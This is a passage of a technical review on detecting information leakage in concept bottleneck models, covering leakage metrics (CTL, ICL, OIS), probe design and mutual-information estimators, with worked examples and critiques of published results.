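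Jointly trained models benefit more from storing extra information when the concept set is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues tested this by removing concepts from five datasets. As a reference, they trained a separate label predictor on the true concepts that remained. This predictor was at least 99.9% accurate with the full concept sets.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
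| TabularToy (correlation 0.25) | 2 of 3 | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 84.0% |

The TabularToy figure can be checked from the definition of the label, which is 1 when at least two of the three concepts are present. The two remaining concepts agree 58% of the time, and their agreement determines the label. Otherwise the predictor can do no better than chance, so its expected accuracy is 0.58 + 0.42/2, or 79%.

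The team trained soft models at three levels of λ on each dataset, for 15 model classes in total. By the leakage criterion, 14 of them leaked more with the incomplete concept set than with the complete one. Label accuracy was about the same for both sets at low λ, but lower for the incomplete set at high λ. One would expect this pattern if leaked information replaces the missing concepts when the concept loss is weak enough to allow it.

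The scores for an incomplete set average over only the remaining concepts, which weakens the comparison. If those concepts tend to leak more than the removed ones, the average rises even if no output has changed. Comparing each remaining concept's CTL before and after the removal would avoid this.

Alshami and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained models on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for visible parts and 158 classes. A predictor given the true concepts identifies the class only about 12% of the time. Three hard models reached 9% to 10%, but an ordinary soft model reached 71% and a concept embedding model 75%, with concept accuracies of 98% to 99%. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from something other than the annotated concepts.

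CTL reflected this difference. It was almost zero for hard models and higher for soft ones, especially on the two datasets with coarse part concepts. But CTL can be small even when the outputs together leak a lot of information. If the classes are equally common, reaching 71% accuracy requires at least 4.3 bits of information about the class. If 4 of those bits were surplus and spread evenly over the 40 outputs without overlap, each output would leak 0.1 bits, and the average CTL would be only 0.014.

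### Label predictors that are too simple

Leakage can also increase when the concepts are complete but the label predictor cannot compute the label from them. For instance, a linear predictor cannot learn a label that is the XOR of two concepts, but the encoder can rearrange its outputs so that the predictor succeeds, as in this constructed example with logits.

| Concepts present | ĉ₁ | ĉ₂ | Sum | Label |
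|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Only the first | 20 | −4 | 16 | 1 |
| Only the second | −4 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Every logit gives at least 98% probability to the correct concept value, and a threshold of 12 on the sum always gives the correct label. If the four combinations are equally common, each true concept on its own carries no information about the label. Each output reveals the label whenever its concept is present, which is half the time, so CTL is 0.5. If the outputs were probabilities instead of logits, the encoder could do the same only by making some correct outputs much less confident.

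To test the effect in trained models, Parisini and colleagues added products of concepts to the label rules of three synthetic datasets. A linear predictor trained on the true concepts reached 68.7% accuracy on TabularToy, 80.7% on dSprites and 85.9% on 3dshapes, compared with 100% under the original rules. They trained soft models with a linear predictor at three levels of λ. Leakage was higher with the new rules in seven of nine model classes, and a high λ generally did not remove the difference.

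A linear predictor should reach 100% on TabularToy in this experiment, not the reported 68.7%. The published rule makes the label 1 when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2, which means that c₃ must be present together with c₁ or c₂. The linear rule c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3 gives the same label in every case. Either the experiment used a different rule or the predictor was not trained well enough. The other two datasets still account for at least four of the seven positive results.

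Moreau and colleagues provide related evidence from models that sort news articles with photographs into four topics using 195 concepts. They replaced the linear predictor with a layer that learns a separate curve for each concept and adds the results. CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145, while label accuracy barely changed. The typical concept error also fell, from 0.220 to 0.107, so the lower leakage may partly reflect better concept learning. A sum of separate curves still cannot compute XOR, so the new layer helps only with tasks where a single concept's contribution is nonlinear.

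### Training a model to reduce its own score

Moreau and colleagues also added CTL to the training loss. They squared the difference instead of clipping it at 0, so that the loss would penalize an output for being either more or less informative about the label than its concept. In the news experiment, this reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while label accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. ICL also fell substantially, although the loss did not include it. They had already found that concepts with high ICL tended to have high CTL, and that poorly detected concepts had higher CTL than the rest.

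Because the difference is squared, the loss can encourage leakage in cases like BLUR. The normalised difference for ĉ₁ in BLUR is −0.19, so the loss is 0.04. Training can remove this loss by making ĉ₁ reveal the label on blurry images without detecting the concept any better, which would be leakage. The loss depends only on the total amount of label information in the output, so it cannot distinguish leakage from better concept detection.

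A model trained to reduce CTL also needs testing with a different metric, because codes like SPLIT KEY let the outputs carry label information while CTL stays at 0. The fall in ICL is somewhat reassuring, but ICL is also 0 for SPLIT KEY.

A low score may also mean that the label predictor does not use the concept outputs. *Measuring What Matters* reports both scores for four architectures that classify images of fictional robots, using one training run of each.

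| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. When the researchers retrained it without concept losses, its accuracy rose in all four runs they compared, for example from 72.1% to 85.6%. CTL and ICL measure the information in the concept outputs, so they cannot detect a second route from the image to the label.

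### Conditioning on all the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues estimate conditional leakage, I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), by training two classifiers. The first predicts the label y from the true concepts c, and the second predicts it from both c and the model's outputs ĉ. Each classifier's average negative log-probability for the correct label, taken over the test cases, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the estimated leakage.

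In SPLIT KEY, the label consists of c₁ and u. The first classifier receives c₁ but has no information about u, so it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to 1 bit of uncertainty. An ideal second classifier recovers u and leaves no uncertainty, so the estimate is 1 bit. If the second classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time, 0.15 bits of uncertainty would remain and the estimate would be 0.85 bits.

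The method needs accurate probabilities as well as correct predictions. It therefore uses temperature scaling, which rescales a classifier's logits by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

Apart from sampling error, a classifier's average log loss on new data is never lower than the true uncertainty, so a weak first classifier makes the leakage estimate too high and a weak second classifier makes it too low. In the XOR example, the true conditional leakage is 0 because the concepts determine the label. Two linear classifiers would give an estimate of 1 bit, because the first cannot learn the rule from the true concepts, while the second can predict the label from the rearranged logits.

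### Synthetic data with adjustable leakage

To test the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which they could control how much information leaks. They constructed the concept outputs directly instead of training a model to produce them.

1. Draw d input features from a normal distribution.
2. Use random weights to combine the first b features into one number per concept. Add noise, convert each number to a probability with a sigmoid, and draw the true concept as 0 or 1 with that probability.
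3. Use other random weights to combine the remaining features into a second number per concept. These numbers are the leakage term. (A further setting, l, excludes some of the remaining features, but the experiments keep it at 0.)
4. For each concept output, add the number from step 2, before its noise, to the leakage term and fresh noise, and apply a sigmoid.
5. Feed the true concepts and the leakage term into a small random neural network, add noise, and draw one of five labels from the resulting probabilities.

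The outputs therefore contain label information from features that do not influence the true concepts. Raising b moves features from the leakage term to the concepts, so the leakage should fall.

The team tested datasets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 cases, with 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, and two levels of noise. For each combination they used 30 values of b and averaged five simulations. Estimated leakage fell as b rose in nearly all settings and classifiers, though some trends were much noisier than others. The trend was clearer with 2,500 features than with 500, and the estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be.

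These results show that the measure usually changes in the right direction, but not whether its values are correct, because the experiment has no exact leakage value in bits to compare them with.

Leakage in the simulated outputs also comes with many concept errors, whereas the difficult cases in practice are models whose concept predictions are nearly all correct. When b is half of d, the concept part and the leakage term contribute about equally to each output. If the features are also independent, equally variable and centred on zero, an output falls on the same side of 0.5 as its true concept only about 75% of the time.

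A preliminary experiment used outputs from trained models instead. The team generated 10,000 cases with 1,000 features, 160 of which the concepts depended on, and jointly trained soft models with different values of λ. Estimated leakage fell as λ rose, for every number of concepts tested, and was lower overall than with the constructed outputs. This agrees with the effect of λ on CTL and ICL. The true concepts in this dataset are incomplete by design, because the label also depends on the leakage term.

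Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by its upper bound, I(x; y | c), which gives 100% in SPLIT KEY. This requires a third classifier that predicts the label from the input and the true concepts. If this classifier is weak, the denominator is too small and the ratio too large, possibly above 100%. When the concepts determine the label, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

### When each approach must give zero

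Conditional leakage, I(y; ĉ | c), is 0 whenever the true concepts determine the label, as in COPY. The full set of true concepts also almost determines the label in all five datasets that Parisini and colleagues used, since a predictor using those concepts was at least 99.9% accurate on each. A perfect estimate of conditional leakage would therefore have been close to 0 for every model they trained on the full concept sets, including those with very low λ. The surplus that CTL detected in those models was label information that the other true concepts could also have supplied.

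CTL and ICL are both 0 when the leak is only in a combination of outputs, as in SPLIT KEY, however accurate the estimates are. Applying the CTL formula to pairs of outputs would detect that case. The two outputs together give 2 bits about the label and the two concepts give 1, so the surplus is 1 bit, or half the label's entropy. CUB has 112 concepts, so this would require scoring 6,216 pairs, and it could still miss a code split across three outputs. The conditional measure can detect leaks in combinations of any size with only two classifiers, as long as the concepts leave some uncertainty about the label and the second classifier can learn the code.

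## How the choice of probe changes the result

OIS and NIS both use trained probes, so their scores depend on the probe as well as the concept outputs. In COPY, ĉ₁ takes the values 0.02, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.98, and the higher value of each pair means that c₂ is present. A linear probe can only rank images by ĉ₁. It puts 0.04 below 0.96, which is the wrong order for c₂, so its AUC is 0.75 and OIS is 0.25. A probe whose output can rise, fall and rise again as ĉ₁ increases recovers c₂ perfectly, and OIS is 0.5.

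A weak probe can miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this happens in language models, where a linear probe can fail even though the structure is present in nonlinear form. But a strong probe can extract information that the label predictor never uses.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much linear and nonlinear probes can disagree. The researchers took representations from models of atomic structures and subtracted everything that a linear regression on chemical composition could predict. They then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of the variance, while boosted decision trees explained 68% to 95%. The researchers call the trees' result inflated and recommend linear probes, because the trees had rebuilt the target from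 nonlinear information that the subtraction left behind. For detecting leakage, however, the nonlinear probe is more suitable, because that information was still in the representation and a nonlinear label predictor could use it.

Most of the proposed solutions come from research on language models, where probes test whether a network's internal vectors contain grammatical information.

### Control tasks

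In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reveals what a representation contains or has just memorised the task. Their probes received a word's vector from ELMo, a language model, and predicted the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They compared the results with those from a control task.

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real tags in their usual proportions.
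2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

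The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the random ones, so it used most of its extra capacity to memorise words. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights all made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy on this task. Dropout, the most popular remedy, did not consistently improve selectivity. The control also changed which ELMo layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

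Selectivity depends heavily on the design of the control. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties because a word's identity was easier to recover from the vectors than its place in the sentence. A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the representation may contain the word identities that the control task requires.

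That objection is even stronger for concept bottleneck models. Suppose each bird species gets a random bit, and a probe predicts this bit well from the output for wing colour. The output must then identify species much better than wing colour alone could. On a control task, the probe's high accuracy would count against it, but here that accuracy is evidence of leakage.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagined a sender who knows the representations and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the representations. Their measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, which can be calculated with an online code.

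1. Send a small first block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Have both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Encode the next block with that probe. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat with larger blocks until all the labels have arrived.

For example, suppose a probe is trained on each of two representations with 1,000 balanced yes/no labels, and in both cases it ends up giving each correct label a probability of 0.9. Encoding a label takes 1 bit while the probe is at chance and 0.152 bits once it reaches that level. If the probe is at chance for only the first 100 labels, the total code length is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or 237 bits. If it is at chance for the first 800, the total is 830 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the first representation is much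 easier to decode.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a standard probe was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%), which would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. The online code gave the correct order, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while description length gave the correct order for all ten. A second version of the description length measure, which also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

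On average, compression cannot save more than the mutual information between the representations and the labels. A short code is therefore good evidence that the representations contain information about the labels, but they may still contain it when the code is long. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the length of an online code depends on the learning algorithm, so slow training lengthens the code even when the representation is informative.

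Description length is also a poor measure of how easily the label predictor can use a code. In a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, the encoder and the predictor adapt to each other over thousands of training steps, so the predictor may easily use a code that a new probe would need far more data to learn.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A probe's expected log loss is never less than the uncertainty about the label that remains given the representation, so subtracting this loss from the label's entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the label. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. They saw no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation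 containing the information for it.

They also showed that a language model's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because the model almost certainly gives every sentence different vectors. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model with a deterministic encoder and continuous outputs will usually give every image in a finite collection a different number. In principle, the probability for "fur" then identifies the image, and an unlimited probe would find the maximum possible leakage in almost any soft model. No probe could learn this mapping from probabilities to images from a sample, but the example shows why the amount of information alone cannot separate good models from bad ones.

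Pimentel and colleagues compared each representation with a control function, a simpler quantity computed from it, such as the identity of the word. The gain is how much more mutual information the representation has with the label than the control does. The true gain cannot be negative, but an estimate can, because the probes for the representation and the control make separate errors. For parts of speech, vectors from the language model BERT had higher estimated mutual information than the control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to controlling the representations, provided the control is random.

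Rounding is a natural control function for a soft concept output. The gain then measures what the exact probability adds to the yes/no answer.

### Information that a given predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(y | ĉ) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves with the outputs, and H_V(y) the lowest without them. The usable information is

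I_V(ĉ → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | ĉ).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text but almost none that a reader with limited computing power can use. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no processing can increase mutual information.

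SPLIT KEY is a small example of this. Its outputs carry r and r XOR u, so they provide 0 usable bits about u to a linear classifier and 1 bit to a network that can compute XOR. Both answers are correct, so a report of leakage should state which predictors it assumes. A larger set of predictors also needs more data. The error bound of Xu and colleagues grows with the complexity of the predictor set V, and they warn that too rich a set can overfit and too simple a set can miss the relationship.

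*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes choosing V so that the probe has the same architecture as the component that receives the representation, which in a concept bottleneck model is the label predictor. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much difference probe choice can make in language models. It compares the accuracy of a model's own output layer on an internal vector before and after a trained network corrects the vector. A large gain in accuracy means that the information is present in a form the output layer cannot use directly.

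*Conditional probing* (2021) adapts usable information to the case where a baseline is already known. One probe receives the baseline and a row of zeros, and another receives the baseline and the representation. The drop in log loss from the first probe to the second measures what the representation adds. To measure impurity, the baseline would be the true concept cᵢ, the representation would be ĉᵢ, and the target would be another concept cⱼ. With sufficiently flexible probes, COPY would score 1 bit and BLUR would score 0. Unlike OIS, this score would not rise with ordinary concept errors.

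### Stable probes can still miss most of the code

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested how their scores depend on probe size by varying the number of hidden units in the probes. They used a soft model and a logit model trained on dSprites with independent concepts. OIS was nearly constant from 32 units upward, and NIS from 16. They concluded that users don't need to tune the probes.

This shows that wider probes would have given much the same scores on those two models, but the probes may still have missed some information. Whether they did can be checked using the planted codes in the other experiment, because every output there determines all five concepts. The calculation below is original to this reference.

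The hidden variables behind any two concepts have a correlation of 0.25, so they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π, or 0.58. This is also the AUC for predicting one true concept from another. An ideal probe would have an AUC of 1 for every pair of concepts, so each of the 20 off-diagonal entries would exceed the oracle's by 0.42, and OIS would be (2/5) × √20 × 0.42 = 0.75. The trained probes gave an OIS of 0.226. If they fell short of the ideal by the same amount for every pair, their off-diagonal AUC was about 0.71.

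Even a linear probe would have given a higher OIS than the published one. Within a band, the output rises with the binary number that encodes the other four concepts, so ranking images by the output alone predicts the concept in the first digit with an AUC of 0.82, and the concepts in the other three digits with AUCs of 0.74, 0.69 and 0.67. These AUCs give an OIS of 0.29. One possible reason for the lower published score is that the output of some trained networks fell slightly within a band instead of rising, which reverses the order there but barely affects the loss.

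The networks did not come close to 0.75 because the code is so finely detailed. Each of the 16 slots in a band is only 0.003 wide. Across a band, the first digit switches once, the second 3 times, the third 7 times and the last 15 times. A probe for the last digit must switch 31 times, counting both bands and the jump between them. Each hidden unit adds at most one bend to the curve, so 32 units are just enough if training puts nearly all the bends in the right places.

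Training was too short for that. With 2,400 training examples, batches of 128 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), a probe gets about 475 updates. Adam, the optimiser that the team used for its other models, typically changes a weight by at most about 0.001 per update at its usual setting. Starting from ordinary initial weights, the slope of the probe's logit could reach at most about 26. Over half a slot, that slope changes the logit by 0.04, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.51. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so even this tiny zigzag would give a perfect score. But it lowers the loss so little that training gets almost no signal to learn it. Adding hidden units would not fix this, so a study that varies only width can miss the problem.

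In the main TabularToy experiments, the label predictor is deeper than an OIS probe and gets much more training. The probe has one hidden layer and gets about 175 updates on 800 examples, while the label predictor is trained together with the encoder for about 18,900 updates on 2,000 examples. OIS probes may therefore be too weak to detect codes that the model itself uses, so the usual worry that a probe is too powerful seems misplaced for OIS.

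The scale of the outputs also affects the result. In COPY, the gap between 0.96 and 0.98 is 0.02 if the model passes on probabilities, but 0.71 if it passes on the corresponding logits. Both contain the same information, but a briefly trained probe will find the code more easily in the logits. This could explain part of the higher OIS that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found for logit models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a suitable family of probes should stay the same when the representation is rescaled or linearly mixed. A 32-unit network meets this condition for rescaling in principle, because its first layer can undo the change, but 25 epochs may not be enough for it to learn to do that.

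### Noise and cost

Small test sets add random error. OIS keeps a fifth of the test data for evaluation, which is only 200 examples in TabularToy. If half of them have the concept, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of 0.04. The error is larger for rare concepts. HAM10K has about 650 test images in the split that Parisini and colleagues used, so about 130 remain for evaluation. A concept present in 10% of them has only 13 positive cases, and the standard error rises to 0.08.

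These errors can only raise a clean model's OIS. With three independent concepts, off-diagonal errors of 0.04 would increase it from 0 to about 0.07. Adding more concepts would not average the error away, because OIS is proportional to the typical size of a difference.

Parisini and colleagues observed this instability in practice, finding OIS "extremely variable" when they evaluated the same model repeatedly with the original settings. Its confidence intervals were too wide to separate pairs of models that behaved very differently when true concepts replaced their predicted ones. OIS was also above zero for hard models on every dataset, and often about as high as for models with substantial leakage. Parisini and colleagues take this as a sign of bias. Random error probably contributes, and so do ordinary concept mistakes.

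Averaging several OIS values reduces the variance of the estimate but not its upward bias. It would be better to average the AUC tables and then compute OIS once. Using five-fold cross-validation instead of a single 20% test split would reduce the standard error in TabularToy from 0.04 to about 0.02.

Repeating the probe training takes a lot of compute when there are many concepts. For CUB, five repeats of the off-diagonal entries alone require 62,160 probes for each model. When concepts are binary, however, the oracle table needs no probes, because a probe can only keep or reverse the order of the two values. Counting how often each pair of concepts occurs together gives the table's AUCs and also removes the training noise from that half of the comparison.

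### Controls for the impurity scores

Three controls would make OIS easier to interpret, and with small changes they would also help with NIS.

One control is to shuffle cⱼ within groups of images, since shuffling it across all images would destroy its real dependence on cᵢ as well as any leakage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could succeed just by detecting that position. For OIS, one would shuffle cⱼ separately among the images where cᵢ is present and those where it is absent. This leaves the oracle's AUC unchanged but breaks any other link between ĉᵢ and cⱼ. An AUC well above the shuffled results is then evidence of surplus information.

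A single shuffle is not enough because its result is random. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles with models from three random seeds. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) kept the data splits fixed and also used the shuffled labels to decide which version of the probe to keep, so neither the control nor the real run had an advantage. For CUB, ten shuffles of every pair would take 124,320 probes, so a random sample of pairs is more realistic. Birds of the same species share annotations in CUB, so the shuffle should move each species as a block to preserve this grouping.

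Another control is to round the outputs to 0 or 1 and run the same probes again. Rounding removes the planted code entirely, so with ideal probes OIS would fall from 0.75 to 0. A model that already outputs hard bits and gets 11% of them wrong scores 0.16 both times, which shows that its impurity comes from concept errors. The drop in OIS indicates how much the exact values contribute to the score. It does not detect leakage through the pattern of mistakes, because rounding preserves that pattern.

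The third control is a probe with the same architecture as the label predictor and at least as much training. If the label predictor is linear, the OIS of COPY is 0.25 with this probe and 0.5 with a flexible one. The lower figure reflects what the label predictor could get from one output at a time, but not whether it does. The higher figure matters if someone later replaces the predictor with a more flexible network, which could use the rest of the code without any change to the concept outputs.

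## How the choice of information estimator changes the result

The definitions of CTL, ICL and conditional leakage use exact mutual information, but an evaluator can only estimate it from a finite sample of outputs. Parisini and colleagues estimate it from the distances between data points, while Makonnen and colleagues do so by training classifiers. Both methods can give a positive score to a model that doesn't leak or a score of zero to one that does.

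### Counting neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced KSG, the estimator behind CTL and ICL, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). For two continuous outputs ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ measured on N images, KSG works as follows.

1. Plot every image as a point, with ĉ₁ as its horizontal coordinate and ĉ₂ as its vertical coordinate.
2. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. Parisini and colleagues set k = 3.
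3. Count how many other points lie within that distance horizontally, whatever their vertical position, and call this n₁. Do the same vertically to get n₂.
4. Average ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1) over all points and subtract the result from ψ(k) + ψ(N).

In symbols, with angle brackets for the average,

I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

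Suppose there are 1,000 images and both counts are 50 for every point. The formula gives 0.92 + 6.91 − 3.92 − 3.92, or about 0. If the outputs depend on each other, the points cluster, so each point's third neighbour is closer and fewer points lie within that distance along either axis. If both counts fall to 25, the formula gives 1.35 nats, or 1.95 bits.

A larger k reduces random error but loses fine detail, and Kraskov and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 4. In their tests, the average estimate was zero whenever the variables were independent, but they could not prove this always holds. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) later proved that KSG converges to the true value as the sample grows.

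### Labels, hard bits and other repeated values

KSG assumes that no two points share a coordinate, which fails when one of the variables is a label or a hard bit. With two hard bits and 1,000 images, nearly every point has at least three exact duplicates, so the distance to its third-nearest neighbour is 0. No point can be closer than that in either variable, so both neighbour counts are 0 and the formula gives 13 bits whatever the data, even though two bits can share at most 1 bit of information.

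Kraskov and colleagues suggest adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to separate the duplicates. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) instead adapts the estimator to one discrete and one continuous variable. CTL needs this kind of estimator because its soft outputs are continuous and its labels are discrete.

1. For each image, find the k-th nearest output among the images with the same label.
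2. Count how many images with any label have outputs within that distance, including the k-th neighbour itself, and call this m.
3. Compute ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m), where N_y is the number of images with that label.
4. Average over all images.

In COPY, where ĉ₁ encodes both concepts, 1,000 images would include about 250 with label 0 and 750 with label 1. The outputs repeat four exact values, so they still need a little noise to separate them. Each value of ĉ₁ occurs with only one label, so the three nearest images with the same label are also the three nearest overall, and m = 3. The last two terms cancel, and the others average 0.81 bits, the correct value.

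If an output contains no information about a balanced yes/no label, an image's third-nearest neighbour with the same label is typically its fifth or sixth nearest overall. An image with m = 5 contributes 0.16 bits and one with m = 6 contributes −0.13 bits. The estimate approaches 0 only because such contributions cancel, so a small sample can easily give a value slightly above or below 0.

Ross compared this method with binning, which groups the outputs into intervals and counts the points in each. On samples of 10,000 points, the best bins held about 100 points for one test distribution and about 600 for another, and there was no way to tell from the data which size to use. Estimates were too high with small bins and too low with large ones. The nearest-neighbour method worked well on both distributions with three neighbours.

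A 20-bin histogram erased the planted codes that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used to test OIS, and trained probes found only part of them. Ross's estimator should recover most of the code without any training. Each of the 32 slots held about 94 of the 3,000 samples on average, so a point's three nearest neighbours would nearly always come from its own slot.

The nearest-neighbour estimator can miss finer differences in the output when classes are small. The bird dataset CUB has about 59 photographs per species, and fewer in a test set, so three neighbours cover at least 5% of a species' photographs.

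Soft outputs can also mix continuous and repeated values. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 is exactly 1, so a very confident model gives many images the same output. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, show that KSG has a bias on such mixtures that does not vanish with more data. When the distance to the k-th neighbour is 0, their estimator replaces k with the number of identical points. They prove that its estimate converges to the true value, and report that it was much more accurate than adding noise or binning.

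| Quantity | Type of variables | Suitable estimator |
|---|---|---|
| I(cᵢ; y) and I(cᵢ; cⱼ) | Both discrete | Counting how often values occur together |
| I(ĉᵢ; y) for a soft output | One continuous, one discrete | Ross |
| I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) for soft outputs | Both continuous | KSG |
| Either of the last two, if some outputs are exactly 0 or 1 | Mixed | Gao and colleagues |

The method of Gao and colleagues reduces to each of the others in the matching case, so it could serve for all four.

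Nearest-neighbour methods could also replace classifiers in estimating conditional leakage. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops such an estimator and proves that it is consistent. The estimator should work with a few concepts, but ten independent, balanced binary concepts have 1,024 combinations. A test set of 2,000 images would contain about two images per combination, too few to find three neighbours with the same true concepts.

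### Negative entropies in ICL

CTL divides by the entropy of the label, which is discrete, while ICL divides by the entropies of the outputs, which can be negative if the outputs are continuous. Suppose a soft output is spread evenly from 0 to 0.05 when the concept is absent and from 0.95 to 1 when it is present. If the two cases are equally common, the output covers a total width of 0.1, so its entropy is log₂ 0.1, or −3.3 bits. Expressed as a percentage from 0 to 100, the same output has an entropy of +3.3 bits. An output spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an entropy of exactly 0.

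ICL divides by √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)), which is undefined if one entropy is positive and the other negative, and zero if either is 0. If both are negative, the signs cancel and the result looks plausible, but it depends on how confident the outputs are. For two outputs that share half a bit, the fraction is 0.15 if both entropies are −3.3 bits and 0.5 if both are −1 bit.

The normalisation makes sense for discrete variables because I(z; z) = H(z), so the fraction is 1 when a variable is compared with itself. This identity fails for a continuous variable, which has infinite mutual information with itself. Replacing H(z) with KSG's estimate of I(z; z) would avoid negative values, but that estimate depends only on the number of images. When z is paired with itself, a point's third neighbour in the plane is also its third neighbour along each axis, so the formula reduces to ψ(N) − ψ(3). This is 8.6 bits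 for 1,000 images and 12.0 bits for 10,000, so the ICL of an unchanged model would fall as the test set grew.

A better choice would be to subtract I(cᵢ; cⱼ) from I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) and divide the difference by √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)). The true concepts are discrete, and their entropies are the same for every model tested on a dataset. The score could then exceed 1, since a continuous output can carry more than one bit of information, but it would not depend on the units of the outputs. Until researchers agree on a convention, anyone comparing a new model with Parisini and colleagues' published values should use their released code.

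### False leakage from clipping

Setting negative differences to 0 biases the score upward. Averaging over many concepts reduces the random variation but not this bias. With 112 clean concepts and independent errors, the average score would be about seven standard errors above 0, so a significance test would wrongly indicate leakage.

The bias is smaller for models that detect their concepts poorly. In BLUR, where half the images are too blurry to show either concept, ĉ₁ has 0.16 fewer bits of information about the label than c₁. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.03 bits, the estimated difference is almost never positive, so CTL₁ is almost always 0. A clean model with accurate concepts could therefore have a higher CTL than a clean model with inaccurate ones. This also weakens the finding that hard models score close to 0, because concept errors make their true differences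 negative, which hides the clipping bias.

Reporting the average difference without clipping would reveal the problem. The within-group shuffle suggested for OIS can also show what score to expect from a clean output. This involves shuffling ĉᵢ among images with the same value of cᵢ, then repeating the whole calculation, including the clipping. If the original score is no higher than the shuffled ones, it is not evidence of leakage.

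### Logits and probabilities from the same model

Mutual information does not change when an invertible function transforms one of the variables. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, use this theorem to construct test data whose mutual information they know. The sigmoid is invertible, so a model's logits and the corresponding probabilities contain the same information about the label. If their CTL values differ, the difference comes from the estimator. (The exception is logits so large that the computer rounds their probabilities to the same number.)

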